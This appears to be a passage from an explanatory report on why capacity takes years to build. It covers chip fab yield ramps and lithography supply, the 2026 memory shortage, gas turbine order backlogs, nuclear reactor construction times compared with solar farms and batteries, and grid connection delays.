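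Parallel tests make each cycle more informative. If they raised the share of defects removed per cycle from 30% to 50%, the large chip in the example would reach a yield of 78% after four cycles, higher than its yield after six cycles at 30%. However, test wafers take up tools that could be making chips for sale.

Engineers can get around the three-month wait more directly by running only part of the process, which they call a short loop. To improve one layer of wiring, a fab can build only that layer and the structures needed to measure it. But a short loop can miss interactions between steps. For example, a residue left by an early step might cause a fault only when a much later step heats the wafer. Engineers therefore tend to use short loops to narrow the options and full runs to confirm the choice.

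Inspecting wafers partway through also helps, because a misaligned layer can show up within days instead of at the end. ASML has introduced a machine for measuring alignment that is 60% more productive than its predecessor, and the company reports that chipmakers are checking their wafers more as manufacturing gets more complicated. But some faults only appear when the finished chip runs.

The easiest way to save cycles is to copy a process that already works. TSMC has allowed a year to equip and start up its second Arizona fab, which leaves room for at most four full three-month cycles, and probably fewer because the tools have to be ready first. That schedule makes sense only if engineers can carry over most of the settings from other fabs. A chipmaker introducing a completely new process can't do this.

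### Adding tools to an existing fab

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that significantly upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, compared with four to five for a new one. Since the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, this leaves 6 to 12 months for installation and for reaching a high yield. Most of the time saved comes from not having to get permits for a new site or construct a building. The existing staff also know how to run the process.

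When a chipmaker adds tools to a fab that has room for them, delivery takes longer than any other step, so getting the machines six months earlier can bring the whole project forward by about six months. A new fab needs a building first, and at TSMC's first Arizona fab, the first tools arrived about two and a half years after the announcement. An EUV machine ordered at the start of a similar project would be ready before the building, even with the waits of late 2026. Faster delivery would save no time there unless the wait grew beyond two and a half years, which it might for customers who can only get machines in 2029 or 2030. Across the whole industry, though, ASML's output limits how many fabs, old or new, chipmakers can equip each year.

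Chipmakers can expand output by upgrading existing fabs only until the cleanrooms are full. Epoch AI expects new fabs to become necessary as a single AI company's investment in computing approaches $300 billion. Chipmakers can avoid part of the wait for a new fab by putting up the building early and equipping it when demand appears.

Upgrading machines that are already in place is faster than either route. Many of ASML's upgrades are mostly software and require little downtime. ASML earned about €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading machines in the third quarter of 2026, roughly €400 million more than it had forecast, mainly because customers bought more upgrades than expected. Those purchases are a good sign that customers badly wanted capacity quickly, but an upgrade raises a fab's output only if lithography was limiting it.

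### The 2026 memory shortage

Memory makers faced these delays in 2026. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking chips of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Demand for ordinary DRAM was rising too. Early in the year, Fouquet predicted that DRAM supply would be very tight in 2026 and most probably beyond, as quoted in heise online's *Lithography systems*. By July, Euronext reported that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest DRAM makers, were all expanding. ASML expected its revenue from memory makers to grow by 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced logic, the chips that do the computing.

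In October, Fouquet said that ASML's large customers, who make both memory and logic chips, expected demand for their products to exceed supply through at least 2028. As an equipment supplier, ASML benefits if customers believe they have to order early, but the date fits the lead times. If a memory maker ordered an EUV machine in October 2026 and got it during 2028, Epoch AI's allowance of 6 to 12 months for installation and ramp-up would put good output between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. Companies that had reserved machines earlier could add capacity sooner.

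Newer memory needs more lithography per wafer, which makes the shortage harder to relieve. A memory maker that moves to the latest process needs more machines to make the same number of wafers, although each wafer should hold more memory.

The shortage could still end early if AI companies cut their spending. Chipmaking has long gone through booms and slumps, and ASML warns that customers may delay or cancel orders in a downturn. Demand is also hard to predict, even for ASML. Besides EUV machines, chipmakers need immersion machines, which shine light of a longer wavelength through a thin film of water to print less demanding layers. During 2025, ASML expected much lower demand for immersion machines in 2026, so it began 2026 producing them slowly. When demand recovered, it had to speed up production again just to match 2025's total of about 130.

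## Why do gas-fired power stations wait years for turbines?

A large gas turbine ordered in late 2026 will probably start generating electricity between 2031 and 2033. Making and installing one takes only about three or four years, but buyers must first wait in a queue because manufacturers have already sold most of what they can make this decade.

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, burning gas heats it, and the hot mixture spins blades that drive a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have won about 90% of orders for heavy-duty (large) turbines since 2015, according to Argus Media's *Philippines, Vietnam face gas turbine shortage* (2025), which summarises a report by the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis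 (IEEFA).

### Slot, factory and site

| Part of the lead time | Large turbine ordered in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wait for a production slot | 1–4 years |
| Manufacture, including castings and forgings | 1–2 years |
| Site work after delivery | 1.5–2 years |
| Order to operation | About 4.5–7 years |

Delivery quotes cover the first two rows together. Most are three to five years, so the total varies less than you would expect from the separate rows.

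Manufacturers rarely publish how long a turbine takes to make, so that row is a rough estimate. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Mitsubishi executive Javier Cavada said lead times were two years immediately after the pandemic and are now five or more. Two years is a reasonable upper limit for manufacture, since even that lead time may have included some waiting.

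GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in July that a heavy-duty turbine could take another 18 months to commission after it leaves the factory in Greenville, South Carolina (GE Vernova, 2026). This excludes site work that crews can do before the turbine arrives, such as building foundations. In March he implied a longer gap of about two years, telling a conference that turbines would arrive in about three years but that customers couldn't commission them for five (transcript, GE Vernova, 2026).

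Part of that gap is probably a second queue, for the engineering firms that build power stations. Strazik described customers in 2026 trying to secure builders for the early 2030s. Getting the turbine a year sooner might not save such a customer any time. In Vietnam, two proposed plants have probably secured turbines but also face other delays, because they still lack contracts for their gas and electricity, according to a study by IEEFA. IEEFA estimates that a plant running on imported liquefied gas can take up to four years even without a turbine shortage.

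### Firm orders and reservations

Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, collected the order books in August.

| Manufacturer | Order book | What it counts | Output per year | Delivery of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 53 GW of firm orders, 63 GW of reservations | 20 GW from July 2026 | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | Firm orders | 15–16 GW in 2026 | About 3 years |
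| Mitsubishi | 35 GW | Large turbines | Due to double from 2024 | 2031–2034 |

(Jaffe also gives 32 GW for Mitsubishi's backlog.)

The totals for GE Vernova and Siemens Energy aren't comparable, because only GE Vernova's includes slot reservations. A customer who reserves a slot pays a deposit, which Strazik put at 20% to 25% of the turbine's price, but may not yet have a builder, a fuel supply or a site. He expects most reservations to become firm orders within 6 to 18 months. Siemens Energy had more firm orders than GE Vernova, and expected its firm orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

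Most new customers now start with a reservation. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's reservations rose from 56 to 63 GW. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that 10 GW of reservations became firm orders in the same period, so about 17 GW of the 20 GW of new contracts the company signed must have been reservations.

It is hard to know how many of these turbines customers will eventually want, because even a firm order can become doubtful after the customer has paid a lot. The Japanese investment company SoftBank ordered turbines for just under 8 GW at one site in Ohio, and by December 2026 GE Vernova had received more than half of the contract's value in cash. But a month earlier, SoftBank had recorded a $3.7 billion charge after revising its purchasing plans for data centre projects, including the one in Ohio, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant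 les 250 milliards*.

### How long the queue is

By Little's law, dividing GE Vernova's queue of 116 GW by 20 GW a year gives a wait of 5.8 years, until spring 2032. At 24 GW a year, the rate it plans for 2028, the wait would be 4.8 years. Adding up the planned production year by year is more accurate, because output will rise during the wait. The company hasn't given a rate for 2029, so the table uses the 2028 rate.

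| Period | Planned output (GW) | Cumulative (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 20 | 30 |
| 2028 | 24 | 54 |
| 2029 | 24 (assumed) | 78 |
| 2030 | 30 | 108 |
| 2031 | 30 | 138 |

On this schedule, GE Vernova would finish the 116 GW in spring 2031, which fits the delivery date it quotes. The firm orders alone would take until late 2028. If most of the reservations fell through, a new buyer could get a turbine in about two and a half years instead of nearly five.

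The queue is still getting longer. In the second quarter, GE Vernova signed 20 GW of contracts and shipped 3 GW. Its order book grew by 16 GW, almost ten months of production at the new rate, so a buyer who waited three months to order could expect delivery about ten months later. Reuters reports that the company expects to have more than 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026 and at least 150 GW a year later, about 90 GW of it firm. On the schedule above, 130 GW would take five years to make and 150 GW almost five and a half, despite the higher output.

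The formula seems to overestimate the wait at Siemens Energy. Its 69 GW backlog would take about four and a half years at 15 or 16 GW a year, but the company quotes three years. One reason may be that its output is rising. It shipped 6 GW in the quarter to June, and at that pace the backlog would take just under three years, although a single quarter can be unusually busy. Customers also don't always take the earliest slot, and an order for 2030 adds to the backlog without delaying anyone who wants a turbine in 2029. In June, Siemens Energy was "booked out" until its 2028 financial year but still had slots for 2029 and 2030.

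Some published waits are longer. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites six years, from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and IEEFA found delivery times of up to seven or eight years. These may be the longest waits rather than typical ones, but a buyer who signs with Mitsubishi for delivery in 2034 could wait that long.

### How many turbines can the world make?

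Estimates of manufacturing capacity differ by a factor of two. IEEFA estimated that the three largest manufacturers produce 30 GW a year, compared with about 80 GW of orders in 2024. Wood Mackenzie estimated world capacity at 60 to 70 GW, compared with 110 GW of orders in late 2025.

IEEFA's figure may have been right for 2024, but it is now too low. GE Vernova planned to make about 16 GW of turbines in 2026 and Siemens Energy 15 or 16 GW, which is more than 30 GW between them. If Mitsubishi made as much as either, the three would make about 47 GW. Other manufacturers have about a tenth of the heavy-duty market, which would bring the total to just over 50 GW.

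The remaining difference could come from what Wood Mackenzie counts. Its figure may include small turbines or the steam turbines in combined-cycle plants, or it may measure what factories could make if they had enough parts. Steam turbines supply roughly a third of a combined-cycle plant's power, so 40 GW of gas turbines is enough for about 60 GW of power stations. The queue depends more on actual shipments than on any of these totals.

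S&P Global also reports that Siemens Energy forecasts installations of 110 to 120 GW a year, but the figure probably means demand, since Siemens Energy calls the market supply-constrained. Cavada likewise puts annual demand above 100 GW. The average was 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic, and factories sized for that level could not meet orders three times as large.

### Castings, forgings and skilled workers

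The blades just behind the burners are probably the hardest parts to make. The gas around them can be hotter than their metal's melting point, so they need internal channels for cooling air and a ceramic coating. To make one, a foundry moulds a wax copy of the blade around a ceramic core and covers it with a ceramic shell. Workers melt out the wax and pour a nickel alloy into the space under vacuum. For the most demanding blades, they cool the metal slowly from one end so that it solidifies as a single crystal, with no internal boundaries where cracks could start. They then dissolve the core, leaving the cooling channels, and inspect the blade. A flaw at almost any stage means scrapping the blade.

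The rotor needs large metal discs. A forge heats an ingot, squeezes it into a disc in a huge press, and heat-treats it. The forge then checks the disc with ultrasound, because a hidden crack could make it burst at 3,000 revolutions a minute or more. The turbine manufacturer machines the discs, assembles the rotor, fits and balances the blades, and puts everything in a casing.

Few foundries and forges can make turbine parts at the size a power station needs, and blade foundries also supply aircraft engine manufacturers, so a turbine factory with spare machines can still run short of parts. Wood Mackenzie says component bottlenecks and a shortage of specialised labour limit output, while Cavada blames the capacity of the whole supply chain.

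GE Vernova's expansion shows roughly how long these limits take to overcome. In 2025 the company added more than 200 machines to its gas turbine factories, most of them in Greenville, and it planned to add about 200 more in 2026. It began hiring workers a year before it needed them so they could train alongside experienced staff. In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) said it was on track to reach an annual rate of 20 GW by the third quarter of 2026. In July 2026 it reported that the increase, from about 3 GW a quarter to 5 GW, was on schedule.

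The next increase depends on suppliers. GE Vernova expects the castings and forgings for 24 GW a year to arrive in 2027, in time for production in 2028. It plans to reach 30 GW in 2030 by adding machines inside its existing buildings. Each step therefore takes about two years, even with no new factory to build. Automation could make some of these increases happen sooner, and Strazik thinks his teams underestimate how much it will speed up the factories. But if castings were the limit, it would help little unless the foundries automated too.

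Overhauls will also take up some of the new capacity. GE Vernova has about 130 of its largest model, the HA, in operation, and 325 including those under contract. Each needs a major overhaul every four years if it runs continuously, which means about 33 overhauls a year now. Strazik expects all 325 to be running by about the start of the 2030s and to reach their first overhaul four years later, which would mean 81 overhauls a year by the middle of the decade. This work will compete with new turbines for parts, but it also makes expansion less risky for a company worried about overbuilding.

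Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add capacity for another 15. Manufacturers' expansion plans aren't certain, though. According to Jaffe, BNP Paribas analyst Moses Sutton told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's final expansion to 30 GW depends on more firm orders.

### Ways round the queue

Some customers pay for an earlier place in the queue. Siemens Energy says buyers will pay a premium because speed is "currently more critical than efficiency". This helps the buyer who pays but doesn't shorten the average wait. Prices have also risen for everyone. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt in 2027, almost three times the 2019 price, so the turbines for a 1 GW plant would cost $600 million instead of about $200 million. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according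 to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж*. Part of that increase is probably because customers are buying more of the smaller turbines, which cost more per kilowatt.

Many of those smaller machines are aeroderivatives, aircraft engines adapted to drive a generator. Each produces 30 to 60 megawatts and can be commissioned in about six months. In Strazik's example, an aeroderivative ships 24 months before a heavy-duty turbine and takes 12 months less to commission, so the customer gets power three years sooner.

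Orders for aeroderivatives are also outpacing shipments. GE Vernova took orders for 61 in the second quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, and shipped 16. At that pace, it would take almost a year to ship one quarter's orders. Developers can also buy older heavy-duty models of 60 to 100 MW. GE Vernova is adding 2 GW of annual production capacity for these models at a factory in France.

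The main drawback of small turbines is that they burn more fuel. Suppose they turn 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, a combined-cycle plant manages 60%, and gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (all three figures are assumptions). Fuel for 1 GW running all year would then cost about $100 million more with the small turbines. A company with an idle data centre might gladly pay that for three years. Over the 20 years that utilities plan for, the extra cost would come to $2 billion.

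That helps explain why Strazik sees small machines mostly as a bridge. Data centre developers also buy piston engines of around 10 MW because they can get them sooner. Once the large turbines start up, they plan to keep the engines as backup in place of the usual diesel generators. A 1 GW site would need about 100 engines, plus spares, so they suit a first phase better than the whole site, though developers can start using each engine as soon as it is ready.

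Fuel cells need no turbine castings or forgings because they produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction. Other companies already sell them, but GE Vernova is still testing its own version. In December 2025 it had little more than a research laboratory for them, and by July it was building an automated production line. Strazik called their lifetime the "fundamental question" and doesn't expect serious talks with customers until 2027. If the cells wear out quickly, the cost of replacements could cancel out the benefit of a low purchase price.

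A refurbished turbine can avoid the wait for a new rotor, but the supply depends on how many suitable plants are closing. Worn blades may need replacing, in which case the buyer still has to wait for castings. Owners of working plants can get some extra power by upgrading their turbines, and GE Vernova reports that spending on upgrades and larger overhauls is rising. An upgrade needs no new site and usually no new gas pipeline, but it adds only a fraction of a new plant's output.

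## Why do nuclear reactors take so much longer than solar farms and batteries?

A solar farm or a grid battery usually takes about a year to build. A nuclear reactor takes about six years in China, and recent ones in the United States and France took 10 to 17 years. Reactors take longer than solar farms mostly because crews have to build most of a reactor on site, in a fixed sequence, with inspections along the way, while they can install thousands of identical solar panels in almost any order. The American and French reactors took longer than Chinese ones mainly because of unfinished designs and inexperienced builders.

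### Construction times compared

| Project | Start of construction to operation |
|---|---|
| Grid battery | 6–12 months |
| Solar farm | 9–18 months |
| Onshore wind farm | 1–2 years |
| Fastest reactors since 2010, mostly in China and South Korea | 4.5–6 years |
| Average reactor in China | 6 years |
| Barakah, United Arab Emirates | 8.5–9 years |
| Vogtle, United States | About 10.5 years |
| Flamanville-3, France | 17 years |

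The first three rows are rough estimates for ordinary projects of around 100 MW, not averages from a database. They exclude time spent on permits and waiting for a grid connection. The figures for Barakah, Vogtle and the fastest reactors come from Union of Informed Citizens' *Nuclear reactors in operation since 2010* (2026). The Chinese average comes from *China's nuclear generation capacity increased by 87% in a decade* (2026), a press report on US government data, which also gives a worldwide average of nine years.

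Recently finished reactors took longer than that. The 16 that started supplying the grid between 2023 and 2025 took 10.9 years on average, and none met its original schedule, according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 as summarised in LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026). These averages leave out unfinished reactors. At V.C. Summer in South Carolina, the owners abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. IAEA's *Under Construction* (2026) counted 77 reactors under construction in July, including four in Argentina, Brazil and Japan. The Status Report treats work in those three countries as suspended, if not terminated, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*.

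South Korea's build times vary more than they appear to in the table. Most of its fastest builds date from the early 2010s, and the larger reactors it finished later took roughly 8 to 11 years. Barakah, which a South Korean company built, also took longer than the fastest Korean projects.

The 17-year figure for Flamanville-3 comes from *EDF Aiming For 70-Month Construction Target For New EPR2 Nuclear Plants* (Davies, 2026). *Nucléaire : la France rattrapée par le climat, l'Ukraine par la guerre* (Infodujour, 2026) gives 18 years to grid connection, probably because it counts earlier site work. The reactor reached full power in December 2025, about a year after it was connected.

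Western countries used to build reactors much faster. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American reactors completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months, but 150 to 200 months had become routine by the late 1970s. France built a long series of similar reactors in 65 to 90 months each. Its state utility, EDF, now wants to build its next design, the EPR2, in 70 months, close to the best of that earlier series. However, the older reactors were smaller and simpler, and EDF doesn't expect the first EPR2 to enter service until 2038.

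China has kept the conditions that France once had. It builds standard designs in batches of 6 to 10 and had 37 reactors under construction in mid-2026, so its crews and suppliers can move from one project to the next. An older American study by Komanoff, cited in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), found that construction time fell by 7% each time a design firm doubled the number of plants it had built. At that rate, a firm would build its 32nd plant in about 30% less time than its first. That would cut Vogtle's 10.5 years to a little over seven. Experience could therefore explain much of the gap with China, though a rate from American plants of the 1970s may not apply today.

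### What went wrong at Vogtle

Vogtle, in Georgia, is the only American plant where a company has recently built large reactors from start to finish. Its owners ordered two AP1000s, a new Westinghouse design. They planned to open them in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion, but the reactors entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Significance of the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (2026) gives estimates of $30 billion to $36 billion for the final cost.

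William Jacobs, the independent monitor who followed construction of the Vogtle nuclear plant throughout, blamed its delays on an unrealistic schedule, poor quality control and an incomplete design. *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (nuclear-news, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Columbia University study of his testimony.

Westinghouse hadn't finished the detailed design when the project started, and it kept changing the design during construction. Manufacturers can't make a part properly without final drawings, so each change could delay the factories and the crews on site. The changes also led to conflicts between what the consortium had built and what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had certified.

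The AP1000 was supposed to need less work on site because factories would make large sections of the buildings, called modules. But the factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, that made many of them had never done nuclear-grade work. While the owners still hoped to open the reactors in late 2017 and 2018, Jacobs told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the schedule depended on two structures being made in Louisiana: the shield building around the reactor and a building for plant equipment.

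Labour productivity was also low. Jacobs and a state official testified that low productivity had been "a continuing issue" and that efforts to improve it had achieved little in the previous year, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in 2017. In 2020 and 2021, crews spent about 1.3 to 1.4 hours on work planned to take one hour, according to Forsyth and colleagues. These figures probably understate the problem, because the plan by then may already have allowed for slow work.

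Westinghouse had agreed to build the reactors for a largely fixed price, so it had to pay much of the extra cost. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the Vogtle Monitoring Group reports that Westinghouse's role then shrank to engineering and design. The bankruptcy disrupted the project, but it can't have caused the original delay, since the first reactor had already missed its 2016 opening date. The fixed price also gave the companies a reason to dispute who had caused each problem. They were in court over $58 million of excavation charges before anyone had poured the first nuclear-grade concrete.

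Problems continued until the end. Crews had to fix wrongly installed supports for electrical cables. The monitors, quoted by the trade magazine ENR, described widespread equipment problems during testing, unauthorised test methods that damaged finished systems, and a critical path that "changes from day to day". The owner then expected to open the first reactor in the third quarter of 2022, but it opened about a year later.

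An unrealistic schedule can cause delays as well as hide them. If managers send electricians into a room before the pipefitters have finished, one crew has to wait or someone has to redo the work. Such a schedule also makes it harder to decide which late part matters most.

It is difficult to say how many months each problem added. Forsyth and colleagues estimated this for a different case by comparing two detailed cost models of American reactors from 1987. The well-run project took 72 months and the typical one took 98. They attributed about nine of the 26 extra months to late deliveries, eight to low productivity and eight to rework. Late deliveries directly caused only 4% of the extra cost, so ranking problems by cost would not show their effect on the schedule. But these results depend on assumed inputs, including a productivity figure taken from Vogtle, so they don't independently confirm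 what happened there.

In *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays*, Adams, a nuclear advocate, blames the delays on a rule change that forced a redesign midway. He argues that this was a one-time problem and that customers can now order designs that already meet the new requirements. A second American AP1000 would probably avoid much of the redesign, but the rule change doesn't explain why the factory couldn't meet quality standards or why managers kept using schedules their crews couldn't meet. A new project could repeat those mistakes, especially if the people who learned from Vogtle have moved on.

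### Why American reactors became more expensive

The American problems go back much further than Vogtle. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) covers five decades of US data. It is about cost rather than time, but much of the extra cost was labour, and wasted labour tends to lengthen a project too.

Across 107 American nuclear plants, construction cost (without interest) rose by 115% for each doubling of total nuclear capacity, even though a reactor design is commonly assumed to get cheaper as companies build more of it. A switch to more expensive designs could have caused the increase, so researchers also looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. Costs rose for all four, and in three cases the first plant was the cheapest.

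Next, they divided the cost of one common Westinghouse plant into 61 items and calculated how much each had contributed to the increase between 1976 and 1987, when the reactor model didn't change. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase. A government database from the time listed new safety rules, designs that changed in response, rework and low morale among the causes.

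They then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. In simplified form, their model of its direct cost is:

cost = volume of material × (price per unit of volume + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)

Workers at nuclear sites installed about half as much concrete per hour in 1987 as in 1976, so the same building took about twice as many hours of concrete work. Productivity fell across US construction in this period, but five to six times faster at nuclear sites. After 1987, most of the increase came from the AP1000's new containment, which has a separate steel shell five times as thick. That design lets air cool the reactor in an emergency without pumps, but it needs more material and labour.

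Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety personnel and inspections interrupting the work. This is weak evidence about safety rules in general, because sorting the causes took a lot of judgement and the building's direct cost is only 3% to 4% of a plant's total.

Their evidence on productivity is more useful for explaining delays. In interviews from the earlier building boom, workers reported being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, or other crews were in the way. Halving that idle time would have let the same workers get two and a half times as much done. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. Prefabricated modules didn't raise overall productivity above earlier levels,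 partly because workers still had to weld them, connect pipes and cables, and carry out extra quality checks.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated that if automation and better site management made placing concrete and reinforcing steel faster, the containment would cost about a third less. It would still cost 30% more than in 1976, because the newer design needs more material.

### Why solar farms go up faster

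A solar farm consists mostly of identical parts that factories have already made and tested. Crews drive steel posts into the ground, attach frames and panels, and run cables to inverters, which convert the panels' current into the kind the grid uses. Batteries arrive in containers that need little more than foundations and connections, so installing them can be even faster. Wind turbines take longer because each one needs a large foundation and a crane, and crews can't lift blades safely in strong wind.

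Suppose a solar farm has 20 blocks and each takes one crew three months (these figures are invented). Five crews would finish the farm in 12 months, and ten would finish in six. If the grid connection is ready, the first blocks can start producing electricity after three months. Now suppose a reactor needs 20 steps of three months each, and each has to wait for the one before. It would take 60 months and produce no electricity until the end. Extra crews would help only if they could shorten individual steps.

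Some work on a reactor can happen in parallel, but the critical path is long. Workers have to excavate the site, pour the base, raise the containment, install the reactor vessel, weld the pipes and lay the cables. Engineers then test the systems under pressure and at operating temperature before anyone can load fuel and raise the power in stages. Inspectors often have to approve one step before the next one covers it. A crew that finds misplaced steel after pouring the concrete may have to break up a wall, whereas a badly fitted solar panel can be replaced in an hour.

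The sequence also makes delays add up. Suppose each of the reactor's 20 steps and each of the solar farm's 20 blocks has a 10% chance of running six months late. On average, the reactor would finish 12 months late, while 18 of the solar blocks would open on time and the other two would open six months late. Both projects have only a 12% chance of finishing everything on time, but a delay to one block of panels barely affects the rest.

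A solar farm has a few parts that every block of panels depends on, such as the substation and its main transformer. Its construction time also excludes the time spent making the panels, whereas much of a reactor is built on site. If panel factories couldn't meet demand, solar developers could also face a queue, as gas turbine buyers do.

A fair comparison of build times also has to account for how much electricity each plant produces. The average reactor produces 83.7% of its maximum output over a year, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Solar panels average perhaps 15%, so matching a 1.1 GW reactor would take about 6 GW of panels, or 60 farms of 100 MW each. Different companies could build these farms at the same time if they had enough land, workers and equipment.

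Large numbers of small projects add up quickly. According to the Status Report figures in Yeniçağ's *Güneş ve rüzgâr enerjisi küresel elektrik üretiminde nükleeri geride bıraktı* (2026), the world added 510 GW of solar, 159 GW of wind and 104 GW of batteries in 2025. At an average output of 15% of capacity, that new solar would generate slightly more electricity than all 77 reactors that the IAEA lists as under construction. But solar generates nothing at night and batteries only store electricity, so the faster option isn't a complete substitute for a reactor.

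### What overruns can and can't show

Nuclear projects also go over budget and over schedule more often, and by more, than other power projects. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research on very large projects that links these overruns to less modular designs and more complicated management.

That pattern fits the explanation above, but an overrun depends on the planned schedule as well as the construction time. A reactor that takes ten years to build has a 100% overrun if the company promised it in five years and none if it promised ten, though customers wait equally long in both cases. Percentages also hide how long the delays are, because a 50% overrun adds six months to a one-year solar farm and three years to a six-year reactor.

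Counting delays among unfinished reactors can understate how many will finish late, because recently started projects haven't had time to fall behind. In mid-2025, 22 to 26 of the 63 reactors under construction were behind schedule, according to pv magazine's *Record nuclear power output in 2024 irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). That is a smaller share than among the 16 recently finished reactors, all of which were late, but many of the 63 had only recently started.

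Comparing project types cannot isolate the effect of modularity, or building from many identical parts, because reactors also differ from solar farms in size, safety rules and the number of companies involved. China's reactors also require long sequences of site work, yet China builds them much faster than the United States or France does. An American project could therefore save several years without making the reactor more like a solar farm.

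### Will small modular reactors be quicker?

A small modular reactor (SMR) usually produces up to about 300 MW, compared with around 1,100 MW for an AP1000. Developers want factories to make most of each SMR so that crews only have to assemble it on site. If a factory made dozens of identical reactors, it could learn from each one, and a power company could start using its first unit while it built the next. In principle, this would give nuclear power some of the advantages of solar.

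The projects under way in 2026 haven't achieved this yet. Ontario Power Generation is building a 300 MW BWRX-300 reactor at Darlington, Canada. In 2021 it hoped to finish as early as 2028, and later aimed for October 2030. In November 2026 it announced that it no longer expected to meet that date or its C$7.7 billion budget, according to The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026). It gave no new date and expects to largely complete a review by mid-2027.

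The company blamed the delay on unfinished engineering for a first-of-a-kind design, which was also affecting construction and suppliers. Vogtle had the same problem. GE Vernova Hitachi, which designed the reactor, also cited other causes, including inflation and procurement. The original plan wasn't especially fast either. Ontario approved construction in May 2025, and the reactor was due to open in October 2030, more than five years later. A good Chinese project takes about as long to build a reactor more than three times the size.

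China's Linglong One has made more progress. Construction began in July 2021, and in June 2026 the reactor was still expected to start operating by the end of that month. It may have missed that date, because the International Energy Agency still listed China among the countries with SMRs under construction in July, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (2026). Either way, it took about five years or more, which is at most about a year less than the average large Chinese reactor. Argentina's 25 MW reactor is much smaller still, but it remains unfinished after construction began in 2014.

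(Yeniçağ's article appears to apply the 10.9-year average to SMRs. That figure covers all the reactors connected between 2023 and 2025, so it can't be used to measure how long SMRs take.)

These are early projects, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a factory could build its twentieth reactor. But they suggest that making a reactor smaller doesn't save much time by itself, because builders still have to finish the design, prepare the ground, install safety systems and test the plant. Moving work into a factory can also slow a project while the factory's workers are still learning, as happened at Lake Charles.

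In September 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority to build a BWRX-300, a small modular reactor (SMR), at Clinch River, but the utility needs another licence before it can load fuel. Amazon, Google and Meta have all signed deals involving SMRs, and *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) puts delivery in the 2030s for all three. Restarting a closed plant is quicker because the reactor is already there. Microsoft expects electricity from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in late 2027, and Google expects it from one in Iowa in 2029.

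Darlington should eventually provide better evidence, because Ontario Power Generation plans to build three more reactors of the same design there. Its budget for all four was C$20.9 billion, which leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the later three, 43% less than for the first. Part of the saving probably comes from sharing roads and buildings, but the rest depends on crews and suppliers improving with practice. If the fourth reactor takes nearly as long to build as the first, it will be hard to argue that factory production has solved the schedule problem.

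## Why do power lines and grid connections take so long?

New grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026). Solar and wind farms take 1 to 5 years and data centres 1 to 3, so they can be ready long before the grid is. Most of a long line's lead time passes before construction, while the developer settles the route and gets permission to use it. Power stations and data centres that don't need a new long-distance line can also wait for years, because the grid operator first has to work out which existing equipment they would overload.

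The 5-to-15-year range is a rule of thumb rather than a recent measurement. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gave the same range in an earlier press release, *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*. The IEA now gives seven years or more for new high-voltage lines alone.

### From plan to finished line

Planners first forecast where people will generate and use electricity, then simulate the grid to see which lines would overload. The developer of a new line picks a corridor and surveys it for towns, rivers, wildlife and military land. It then negotiates with each landowner, usually for an easement, which lets it put up towers and wires while the owner keeps the land. Each authority along the route has to approve the line. Finally, the developer orders the equipment, and crews clear access roads, pour foundations, put up towers and string the wires.

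The route, the land rights and the approvals depend on one another. An authority can't assess a line without knowing its route, but the developer may have to change that route to satisfy a landowner or another authority. The developer then has to take the new route back to the first authority.

One refusal can also hold up a whole power line, whereas a solar developer who is refused can look for another field. Suppose a line crosses 500 properties and each owner has a 99% chance of agreeing within a year (both numbers are invented). After a year, five owners on average would still not have agreed, and the chance that everyone had agreed would be below 1%. The line's developer would then have to route around the holdouts or, where the law allows it, force a sale through the courts.

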